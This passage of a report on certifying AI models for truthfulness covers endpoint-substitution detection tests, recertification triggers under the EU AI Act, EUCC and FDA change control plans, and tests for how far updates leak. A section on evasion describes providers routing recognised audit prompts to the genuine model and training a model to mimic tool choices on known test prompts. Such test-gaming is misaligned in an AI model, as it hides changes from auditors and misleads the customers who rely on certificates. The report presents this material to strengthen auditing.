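Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what the certificate covers. If it covers a model, the system prompt is irrelevant and the tool test is the better choice. If it covers the pharmacy's assistant, the certifier needs to know about a new system prompt, and a test that ignores it could miss an instruction that makes the answers less truthful. The chain could run both kinds of test on its provider's service. If only the text-based test detected a change, the chain would have reason to suspect hidden instructions or new settings before suspecting a new model.

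An API usually reports how many tokens it received, so a checker can also look for an unexplained surplus, which suggests that the host added text. Wang and colleagues found that the token counts for 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter didn't match the model's official chat format.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with an even simpler method. They asked each model to choose from lists of items such as letters, numbers and colours, because models have surprisingly consistent preferences. For each of five questions, they calculated the chi-squared statistic, which is the sum of

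(observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

over all the choices. They then combined the five results in a way that lets strong evidence from one question outweigh weak evidence from the others. For the four models they examined most closely, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents per audit.

However, harmless changes to settings often cause false alarms. The test almost always reported a difference when DeepSeek Flash was still running but was instructed to answer in lower case or in a fixed data format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on reply length. In simulations, the same preferences helped to identify a substitute if the auditor already had a profile of it.

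*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for changes of any kind. It converts short replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how much farther apart, on average, replies from two different samples are than replies from the same sample. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, new serving software and 8-bit compression at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it detected a change at the host Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, but nobody measured whether the answers had become less true.

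The methods place quite different demands on an auditor.

| Method | Requests per check | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 | A trusted copy of the model or an earlier sample |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 in the experiments | An API that reports log probabilities, and an earlier sample |
| Border inputs | 15 | Control of the temperature, and a search for near ties |
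| Leshin and colleagues' monitor | 800 | An earlier sample |
| Tool choices | 1,000 | A model that uses tools, and a trusted copy |
| Miao and colleagues' choice questions | 250 | A trusted copy, with 5,000 requests to record its preferences |

### False alarms, missed changes and evasion

A false-alarm rate of 5% is tolerable for one audit but not for continuous monitoring. An hourly test at that rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Researchers reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team reported a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and Leshin and colleagues accumulate evidence across successive checks. With either precaution, small changes take longer to detect or are missed.

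Rare faults are also easy to miss. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, an auditor sending 250 requests would have had about two misrouted, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. Tests from one account may reach different servers than the pharmacy's customers do.

A monitor that sends only the letter "x" can also miss changes in the rest of the application. That prompt will not make the assistant retrieve a leaflet about lisinopril, so the monitor would miss an error in the leaflet. The chain would have to add fixed questions that draw on its documents and compare those answers too. The comparison would only show that the answers had changed, so the laboratory would have to judge them again to find out whether they had become less truthful.

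Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could hide a change by recognising known test questions and sending them to the genuine model, while a cheaper model answers everything else. The provider could also split requests between the two models at random, which makes the change harder to detect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a mix of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed as GPT-4o when the genuine model handled half the requests, but not when it handled 40%. A provider that hides a change this way therefore gives up much of the saving.

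Secret prompts make evasion harder. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 prompts. It passed the test on those prompts but failed on 12 it hadn't seen. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend publishing some prompts, so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeping others private and replacing them regularly. If results change on the private prompts but not on the public ones, the provider may have adapted to the public set. They still think that, of their two approaches, only attestation can deal with a determined provider.

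The private prompts have to look like ordinary traffic, which may mean sending them from several accounts and locations. This could conflict with providers' terms of service, some of which already restrict benchmarking. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to respect those terms, but asking for permission alerts the provider. A certifier could resolve this by agreeing with the provider in advance to unannounced tests from unidentified accounts.

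Providers can also obstruct an audit unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token test there. OpenAI's own API still allowed the test.

### What a certificate holder would have to publish

A customer could check the match only if the pharmacy chain published more than a model's name and a date. The table lists what the chain could publish on a page linked from the certificate.

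| Published item | Who could check it | What a match would show |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier for the whole configuration, which the assistant also displays | Any customer | The chain claims to be running the certified version |
| The provider, host, dated snapshot and settings | The certifier, from the chain's requests and invoices | The chain is asking for the certified model |
| Hashes of the system prompt, filters and document collection | An auditor with access to the files, or anyone if the chain publishes them | These files are the certified ones |
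| The accepted attestation reports, if the provider offers attestation | The customer's software | The provider's part of the answer came from a certified configuration |
| The public test prompts, the answers to them, the statistical test and its alarm threshold | Anyone who may use the same service | The test has detected no change in the model's behaviour |
| A log of every check, including alarms and the results of private prompts | The certifier | The chain has not left out unfavourable results |

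The laboratory should collect the comparison answers during the truthfulness test, using the same host and settings. If it collected them a month later, the monitor could show that the service had not changed since then, but not that it was still the system the laboratory had tested.

Most customers will compare only the identifier in the chat window with the one on the certifier's website. That comparison proves little if the chain can display any identifier it likes, so the certifier should also make unannounced visits to the chain's website and compare the live configuration with its own records. These visits would not confirm which model the provider is running, and none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard gives outsiders a way to tie an API response to an evaluation. Without attestation, the chain could accurately claim that its own files match the certified ones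 and that monitoring has found no change in the provider's model since the test, but it could not claim to have proved that the model is the same.

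## Which changes should require recertification?

A certificate should lapse when a change makes it doubtful that the falsehood rate F is still within the certified limit. Nobody can reliably judge this from the change alone. Rewriting replies in a warmer tone raised error rates in Ibrahim and colleagues' models, while many 4-bit copies did almost as well as the originals. A certifier therefore has to decide in advance which changes require a new test. Any rule will sometimes waste the company's money on a test when F is still within the limit, and sometimes leave customers relying on a false claim because no test was required after F passed the limit.

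### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest rule is to require new evidence whenever a part listed in the certificate changes, such as the model snapshot, the system prompt or the filters. The pharmacy chain can apply this rule before a change reaches customers, without judging any answers. But correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt triggers it, just as adding an instruction to answer in one sentence does. The rule also misses changes to unlisted parts, changes that the provider doesn't announce, and facts that become outdated while every part stays the same.

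A certifier can instead measure how often the answers are false and require a new test when that rate passes a limit. This can catch a silent update, but only after customers have received the changed answers, and a small sample misses many changes. Suppose the limit is 1%, and each month a pharmacist judges 300 answers and raises an alarm if six or more are false. If F is really 0.5%, a false alarm occurs in about one month in 230. If F has risen to 3%, the pharmacist has an 89% chance of catching it in the first month, but if F has risen to 1.5%, the chance is only 30%. Lowering the alarm threshold to four false answers raises that chance to 66%, but a false alarm then occurs about every fifteen months. The cheaper monitors described earlier can't replace the pharmacist, because they don't judge truth.

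A change of use alters D, the mix of questions, and may leave the system itself unchanged. The pharmacy chain would know if it decided to offer the assistant to hospital doctors, but it might not notice customers gradually asking more about children's doses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists changes in human behaviour and task scope among those that can make a well-supported claim lapse. A trigger based on the stated purpose misses gradual shifts in use because the purpose on paper stays the same. It can also require a pointless test when a company rewrites a product's description but people use the product as before.

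An expiry date works even if nobody measures or reports anything, but it doesn't depend on whether the system has changed. If a certificate lasts a year and an unnoticed change is equally likely on any day, the certificate will be wrong for six months on average before it expires. A company whose system never changes pays for the same yearly test as one that edits its prompt every week.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

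The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bases its rule on compliance and intended use. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system has reached the market or entered service, that meets both of these conditions:

- the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment;
- the change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

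Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if it stays with its current user. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The pharmacy's assistant is probably not high-risk while it only gives information about medicines. It could become high-risk if the chain used it to decide which patients need emergency care, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

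A truthfulness certifier could borrow the Act's definition for any system, but it sets no numerical threshold. Accuracy is one of the requirements, and the provider declares its own level, so whether a rise in false answers affects compliance depends partly on the level it declared.

The Act is also unclear about how certain the effect has to be. Under the European Union's *Recital 128* (2024), an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, a system counts as new when a change "may affect" its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Article 3(23) covers only changes that do affect compliance. The difference matters a great deal for language models because almost any fine-tuning may affect accuracy. On the narrower reading, a provider has to run much of the new test to find out whether it needs one. A provider could defend the narrower reading, because recitals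 help courts interpret an act but don't override its articles.

### Grey areas in the Act

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through several cases. It was written for the research centre CERRE, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In its clearest case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses the system to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records unlike its training data, and adds a tool that analyses videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification unless they were anticipated in the initial assessment.

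Schnurr finds the answer less clear when only one thing changes. The retailer might use the same system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might also replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, as happens to the pharmacy when its provider releases a new snapshot. The answer then depends on which changes the initial assessment anticipated. A provider that describes its system broadly at the start may need fewer reassessments later, and he calls this a strategic choice.

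A system can also become less accurate because another system changed. In Schnurr's hospital example, a vendor updates a tool that scores patients' risk before surgery, making its scores for elderly patients more accurate. Another vendor's ward alarm uses those scores to set its thresholds. Its vendor validated the alarm on the old scores, so it may perform worse with the new ones even though nobody changed the alarm itself. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat several systems as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. This rule helps establish whether the combination is high-risk, but not which vendor's update requires a new assessment.

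Some critics argue that the Act leaves unclear when a changed system is still the same system. Ferrario thinks the Act does settle this, but only implicitly, through its rule on substantial modification. He argues that it lacks a test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same system.

Ferrario's example shows that the implicit rule leaves much room for dispute. A hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

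Ferrario compares a system before and after a change in the same way as two separate systems, by their function, their requirements and how well they meet those requirements. The fairness constraints changed the requirements, so the hospital has a new system unless the provider had planned for those constraints. Taken literally, the criterion would also make a system new whenever its falsehood rate improved, so a certifier would need to let the rate vary somewhat within the limit.

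Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the Act's test is too coarse for users. Retraining a system or changing its interface may not require reassessment, but may still change how much users should rely on the output. They propose thresholds for when to tell users about such changes. With a 1% limit on F, a rise from 0.3% to 0.8% would leave the certificate valid but would be worth telling users about.

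### The compute threshold

The Commission has a separate rule for companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under its July 2025 guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model carries systemic risk. The Commission called the threshold indicative and expected few modifications to reach it.

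The pharmacy chain would fall far below the threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens processed, so for a given model only the number of tokens matters. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts the one-third threshold at about 5 trillion. The 3,667 replies in Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth experiment, at an assumed 300 tokens each, total about 1.1 million tokens. One pass through them would use less than a four-millionth of the threshold, yet training on those replies made all five models less accurate.

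Abraham and Bucknall note that the threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the software around the model.

### Postponed dates and missing guidance

The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, postponed them. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates. Rules for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and border control will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a twelve-month delay.

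The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on providers' obligations is to follow. In June, Schnurr said that guidelines on substantial modification were still being prepared, and the Commission does not appear to have issued them by October.

### Common Criteria and EUCC

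Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its certificates name the exact version and configuration that a laboratory evaluated, so strictly speaking an altered version is not certified. To avoid a full evaluation after every patch, the developer writes an impact analysis report, which describes each change, identifies the evidence it affects and assesses the effect on security.

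The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. A minor change requires only a short maintenance report. A major change requires a re-evaluation, though the laboratory may reuse earlier results that still hold. Several minor changes can together count as a major one.

EUCC, the European scheme based on Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025 and uses the same distinction. The certification body issues a new certificate for a modified product even if the change is minor. Certificates normally last no more than five years. The scheme also provides for reassessing an unchanged product, because attackers may have found new methods. A truthfulness certifier would need a similar procedure for unchanged systems whose answers have become outdated.

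Impact analysis works less well for language models. An engineer who redesigns a firewall's menus can often show that the encryption code is untouched, but nobody can trace how a new sentence in a system prompt will affect an answer about lisinopril, so the pharmacy's report would have to contain test results. The rule about accumulated minor changes works better for the assistant. Adding fifty leaflets in a week may be a minor change, but after a year of such changes the chain could have replaced half the collection.

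### US voting systems

The US Election Assistance Commission certifies specific versions of voting systems. Its programme is voluntary, although many states require federal certification or testing. A testing laboratory produces a "trusted build" by compiling the vendor's source code under controlled conditions and recording hashes of the result. Election officials can compare those hashes with hashes of the software on their own machines.

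A vendor that modifies a certified system must have the new version tested and certified unless the change is de minimis, meaning it does not materially alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation. A change doesn't qualify if it has a reasonable and identifiable potential to affect performance. This test resembles the "may affect" wording of Recital 128. A laboratory must endorse the vendor's claim that a change is de minimis, and the commission must approve it.

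Few prompt edits would qualify under this standard, because even a request for short answers, like the one Giskard tested, has an identifiable potential to affect truthfulness.

Election officials load a new ballot definition, with its own contests and candidates, for each election without having the voting software recertified. Before the election, they run test ballots whose correct totals they know. The pharmacy could handle leaflets in a similar way, by asking the software a short set of questions with known answers after each batch of changes. This test would be less conclusive, because a new leaflet can also affect answers about a different drug if the software retrieves it by mistake.

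### Triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each of which creates a different duty for the provider of a hosted model.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores pass a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a dangerous new ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation and possibly reconsider the model's legal status |
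| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | Someone changes the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed period |

Under this arrangement, small changes require little work, since a provider that corrects a spelling mistake only has to log it. But a prompt edit that made an assistant invent facts would also require only disclosure, unless its effect set off another trigger. For a truthfulness certificate, the benchmark suite would have to include questions that test for false answers.

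Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative but give no figures, and they leave open which behaviours should count. They expect some providers to tune their systems to the test prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Keeping the prompts private would only partly prevent this.

### A 30% trigger for aircraft software

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, do give a number. They designed a certification process for machine learning in aircraft where a failure would have only minor consequences, and applied it to a program that recognises military and civilian vehicles from the air. Four events require recertification:

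- accuracy falls below the required level;
- the distribution of the data, or the model's architecture, changes by more than 30%;
- operating conditions change in a major way, for example through a new mission;
- the way the system handles uncertain cases changes.

The paper doesn't derive the 30% figure or explain how to measure a percentage change in an architecture. When Sridhar and colleagues added noise to the test images, the program had 79% precision and 75% recall, and its predictions shifted by less than 30%. They concluded that it didn't need recertification. This one test can't establish that 30% is the right threshold.

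A truthfulness certifier could derive a threshold from the certified limit. In an earlier example, the pharmacy's assistant answered 8% of medical questions and 0.5% of other questions falsely, and medical questions made up 10% of the total. If a share v of all questions shifts from other subjects to medicine,

rise in F = v × (8% − 0.5%).

F starts at 1.25% and the limit is 2%, a margin of 0.75 points, so the assistant stays within the limit only if v is at most 0.75 ÷ 7.5, or 10%. The bad winter in that example shifted 20% of questions and raised F to 2.75%, but a 30% trigger would not have required a new test. The 10% threshold is also only illustrative because it depends on invented rates, but a laboratory that had measured the rates for each subject could use the same calculation.

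The trigger for uncertain cases suits the pharmacy well. If the chain changed its instruction about when to send customers to a pharmacist, the assistant might start answering questions it used to refer, and some of those answers would probably be false.

Sridhar and colleagues also combine their findings into one weighted score, which can hide poor monitoring. The vehicle program scored 90.0 for verification but 52.5 for quality assurance, which includes monitoring after certification. Good test results offset the poor monitoring, so the overall score was 74.7, which counts as "moderate assurance". Yet poor monitoring makes it more likely that a change that should trigger recertification will go unnoticed.

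### Suspension and revocation

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) avoids this kind of averaging by requiring a system to reach a threshold on each of five scores: risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. An authority would issue a signed certificate, with an expiry date, for one deployment in a particular country and field. It could suspend or revoke the certificate if a material incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators updated the thresholds.

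Faulty evidence or a new threshold can end a certificate even if the system hasn't changed. A truthfulness scheme would need both grounds for ending one, because a laboratory may discover that its grader missed false answers, and Evans and colleagues' standard of negligence rises as other AI systems improve.

Saparning leaves the thresholds to regulators and reports no trial of the scheme. It also doesn't specify which grounds justify suspending a certificate and which justify revoking it. For a truthfulness certificate, an unexplained alarm from a monitor would justify suspension while the laboratory investigates, since the alarm may be false. Falsified test results would justify revocation.

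### Seven changes to the pharmacy's assistant

None of these rules was written for a medicines assistant, so the entries below are judgements about how each would apply. The EU column assumes that the assistant already counts as high-risk.

| Change | EU AI Act | EUCC and US voting rules | Abraham and Bucknall | Sridhar and colleagues | Saparning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance | New version, probably needing a substantial new test | Full re-evaluation if scores pass a threshold | Recertify if accuracy falls too low or the architecture changes by over 30% | Suspend or revoke if the change exceeds the approved scope |
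| Fine-tuning on pharmacists' replies | Same as for a new snapshot; far below the compute threshold | New version, probably needing a substantial new test | Full re-evaluation if scores pass a threshold | Recertify if accuracy falls too low | Suspend or revoke if the change exceeds the approved scope |
| Prompt edit | Unclear, especially if the edit resembles an ordinary change of settings | Short review if the effect is demonstrably small | Log and disclose | Recertify if it changes the treatment of uncertain cases | Depends on the wording of the scope |
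| New documents | No new assessment if planned | No recertification if the certificate treats documents as data | Unclear, because the retrieval software stays the same | Recertify if the data distribution changes by over 30% | Depends on the wording of the scope |
| New filter | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance | Short review or new test, depending on the effect | Log and disclose; full re-evaluation if refusals change significantly | Recertify if accuracy falls too low | Depends on the wording of the scope |
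| New host | Recital 128 favours a new assessment if the software architecture changes | Review of the new configuration | No duty unless scores or answers move past a threshold | Recertify if this is a major change in operating conditions | Unclear, because the definition of a deployment doesn't mention the host |
| New use, such as emergency triage | New assessment if unplanned | Outside the certified use | No trigger for a change of use | Recertify | Outside the approved scope |

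### Where the rules disagree

The rules differ most over prompt edits. If the pharmacy chain told its assistant to reply in one sentence, Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would require disclosure, while an EUCC-style review would require the chain to show that the edit had little effect. Giskard's results on short answers and OpenAI's on strict output formats support the stricter approach.

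Every rule except Abraham and Bucknall's requires new evidence when a model's use changes. Theirs addresses providers of hosted models, not the companies that decide how to use them. A truthfulness certificate must require new evidence when the use changes, because its claim applies only to the distribution of questions that the laboratory tested.

The disagreement about hosts is over whether to act on a known change or wait for a measured effect. In August 2025, the share of misdirected Claude requests differed greatly between hosts, so a certifier has good reason to require a test before the pharmacy moves to another host. If a provider moves the model to different servers without telling anyone, only monitoring or the certificate's expiry date can trigger a new test.

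For changes to documents, the share of customers' questions that draw on changed leaflets is a better trigger than the share of leaflets replaced, because F can rise by no more than the share of questions affected. The share of leaflets replaced is a poor measure of risk because, at fifty a week, the chain would need thirty weeks to replace 30% of its 5,000 leaflets, but it could replace every leaflet on blood-pressure drugs in the first week.

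A truthfulness certificate should therefore combine the triggers. A new snapshot, fine-tuning, a new host or a new use should suspend the certificate until the laboratory has new results. Edits to prompts and filters should require a test before release unless the certifier agrees that they are harmless. Each batch of new leaflets should require a check using a few questions with known answers, with a larger test once the additions affect more questions than the margin allows. Monitoring and an expiry date would cover unreported changes, and the certificate should expire no later than the date the provider plans to withdraw the model.

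The certifier should also decide which changes count as minor, as it does under EUCC. The pharmacy chain pays for each new test, so it has an incentive to describe every change as too small to need one.

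## Can a certificate be carried over to an updated system?

A certifier can approve some kinds of update in advance, but each new version still has to pass a test before the certificate covers it. Suppose the pharmacy chain runs its own model and wants to retrain it every quarter on the latest advice on blood-pressure drugs. If fine-tuning suspends the certificate, the assistant needs a full new test four times a year. One way to reduce that burden comes from US medical-device law, which lets a manufacturer agree its planned changes with the regulator beforehand. A new statistical method addresses the related problem of showing that an update changed only what its developer meant to change.

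### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in an application. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. An FDA official said in a January 2025 webinar that the law covers devices of every type, not only software.

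The latest guidance for devices that use AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It isn't binding, and it recommends the same three parts as the FDA's edition of December 2024, which describes them as follows:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain, test and release each change, and sets the criteria the change must meet.
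- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe and effective.

The final test should use data that is independent of the training data and generally comes from different sites. The FDA also recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and updating the label with the device's current performance as changes take effect.

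For the pharmacy's retraining, the description might be "new advice on blood-pressure drugs, from the regulator's published leaflets". The protocol might require no false answers to 300 fresh questions, some of them about other drugs. The impact assessment would have to cover the interference between similar items that Kaplan and colleagues found.

### When an update fails its criteria

Before releasing an update, a manufacturer checks whether the plan includes the change and whether its staff followed the protocol. If both are true, it records the change and releases the update. If the plan doesn't include the change, the manufacturer uses the FDA's ordinary rules to determine whether it needs to apply again.

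If a planned change misses its performance criteria, the FDA treats this as a deviation from the plan, and the manufacturer will probably need a new application before releasing the update. The manufacturer may instead drop the update, since choosing not to make a planned change isn't a deviation. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 edition of the guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission.

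A truthfulness certifier could adopt the same rule. The old version would keep its certificate, and the chain would keep using that version until an update passed. This works only while the old version is available, which the chain can't guarantee if a provider hosts the model.

The plan should also limit repeated attempts. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one of fourteen will pass is more than half. The chain should therefore have to include a record of every training run, as the recipe cards of Choi and colleagues do. They suggest that regulators could also make a tolerated failure rate part of the acceptance criteria for retrained models.

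Change control plans cover changes that the manufacturer makes, so they don't help when a provider independently updates the underlying model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model, but sets no policy. The agency invited comments until 19 October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

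### Declaring where an update will act

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, point out that FDA plans and the EU's exemption for predetermined changes both presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where its developer said it would. They knew of no method for producing that evidence for language models, so they designed one:

1. Before training, the developer defines a region of inputs where the update should act, such as "questions about blood-pressure drugs", and publishes a hash of the definition.
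2. The developer trains the new model.
3. The operator runs the old and new models on the same real questions and sets aside those inside the region.
4. For the remaining questions, software counts how often the two models make different decisions.

The leakage, λ, is the probability that the two models decide differently on a question outside the region. The operator can measure it on ordinary customers' questions without knowing the right answers.

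The hash stops the developer from redrawing the region afterwards to include every change. The developer could still declare a region that contains all possible questions, which would make leakage zero and the result meaningless. Usama and Qadir therefore report the region's share of all questions, m, alongside the leakage.

### Why a limit on total change rejects useful updates

It would be simpler to limit how often the two models differ on any question. That total is

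total change = m × (change rate inside the region) + (1 − m) × λ.

Suppose 10% of the pharmacy's questions concern blood-pressure drugs, and new advice changes half of those answers. A perfect update would then change 5% of all answers and fail a limit set just below 5%. It would pass a 10% limit, but so would an update that also changed 5.6% of the answers on other subjects. In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, the intended changes alone affected 2.1% of all decisions.

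An accuracy test can miss the problem too, because gains and losses cancel out. In one experiment, training a Qwen model on medical exam questions raised its accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 percentage points. But 9.9% of its decisions on those subjects changed, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. A customer who asked a question that the model had previously answered correctly could now get a wrong answer, despite the higher average.

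### A test that allows continuous checking

An operator will want to watch the count as it grows and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because each look is another chance to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at a limit of 2%, which a test with 95% confidence should pass at most 5% of the time. When they recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five questions, 33% of the updates passed.

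Their main test compares two explanations of the results. For any possible leakage p, let

M = (average probability of the results over all leakage rates from 0 to 1) ÷ (probability of the results if leakage is p).

The average gives every rate equal weight (a uniform prior). If the true leakage is p, M starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise or fall, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The operator can therefore check M after every question and rule out p once M reaches 20. The update passes when the operator has ruled out every rate above the limit.

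Suppose the limit on leakage is 5%, the required confidence is 95%, and the operator fixes the number of test questions, n, beforehand. If leakage is 5%, the chance of seeing no changed decisions is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for n = 58 and 4.8% for n = 59, so 59 questions are enough if no decisions change.

For the continuous test, the average probability of seeing no changes in t questions is 1/(t + 1), so

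M = 1 ÷ ((t + 1) × 0.95ᵗ).

M reaches 20 when (t + 1) × 0.95ᵗ falls to 5%. The product is 5.03% at t = 157 and 4.81% at t = 158. The continuous test therefore needs 158 questions, almost three times as many as the fixed one.

If one decision changes, the continuous test needs 210 questions. A fixed test that allows one change needs 93, but the operator must decide to allow it before starting. Usama and Qadir also offer a shorter continuous test for a single limit chosen in advance, which needs about 68 questions if no decision changes. A certifier would usually prefer that version, since a certificate includes a specific limit anyway.

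Both continuous tests assume that the questions are independent draws from real use and that nobody used them to train or choose the update. If the developer tries four candidates and releases the best, the permitted error must be divided among them, so each must pass at 98.75% confidence. This raises the minimum for the main test from 158 to 188 questions.

### Adding up several updates

Small changes can accumulate over a series of updates. If an answer outside every declared region differs between the original model and the latest one, at least one update must have changed it. The total drift outside the regions is therefore no more than the sum of what the individual updates leaked:

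drift after T updates ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T,

where ℓ is the share of all questions that lie outside an update's region and receive a different decision. Four updates with a 5% limit each could have changed up to 20% of answers, and after twenty the bound reaches 100% and says nothing.

The chance of a mistaken pass also accumulates across updates. To keep the total at or below 5% however many updates there are, Usama and Qadir allow a 3.04% chance on the first update, 0.76% on the second, and ever smaller chances after that. If no changes are observed, the first update needs 169 questions and the fourth needs 229. The operator should collect new questions for each update, because a model chosen for its result on one set is no longer independent of that set.

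Comparing the latest model directly with the original gives a tighter bound on drift than adding up the bounds for each update. In an experiment with four successive updates, the summed bounds for the more careful kind of training were 12.0% for a Qwen model and 17.6% for a Llama model. The direct comparison gave bounds of 5.2% and 6.8%, and the measured drift was 4.3% and 5.8%. Similarly, under US device law, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with an earlier one that has a change control plan, it must use the earlier device as it was before any changes under the plan.

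Neither bound covers the declared regions. If the pharmacy chain declares blood-pressure drugs in spring, antibiotics in summer and children's doses in autumn, the original test supports less of the certificate each time, and the laboratory has to retest those subjects.

### How far ordinary updates spread

Usama and Qadir tested their method on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. The model's decision on each question is the option letter it ranks highest. The medical update used 2,000 exam questions, and the legal update used 2,000 case-law questions. The policy update trained the model to label science and technology news as business. The table shows one training run for each update, using LoRA adapters. The last column is for a training method called anchoring.

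| Model and update | Questions in declared region | Changed decisions that fell inside it | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 18.4% | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, legal | 11.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, policy | 8.9% | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 18.4% | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 11.1% | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
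| Llama 3.1 8B, policy | 8.9% | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Across all the medical, legal and policy runs, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. No update with ordinary LoRA training could pass even a 5% limit. Earlier experiments had shown that fine-tuning can cause factual errors outside its subject, and these runs measured the spread for ordinary, well-intended updates.

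A flaw in the training data caused part of the policy result. Science was always option D and business was always option C, so the model learned to choose C more often in general. Shuffling the options reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% in Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% in Llama, but both rates are still too high.

A reader of the update's description also could not have predicted where the changes would occur. A language model that judged whether each question fell within the described scope predicted the changes about as well as guessing. A short trial run of the same training predicted them much better in seven of eight cases, but a developer using it would have had to declare 19–40% of all questions to keep leakage at 5%.

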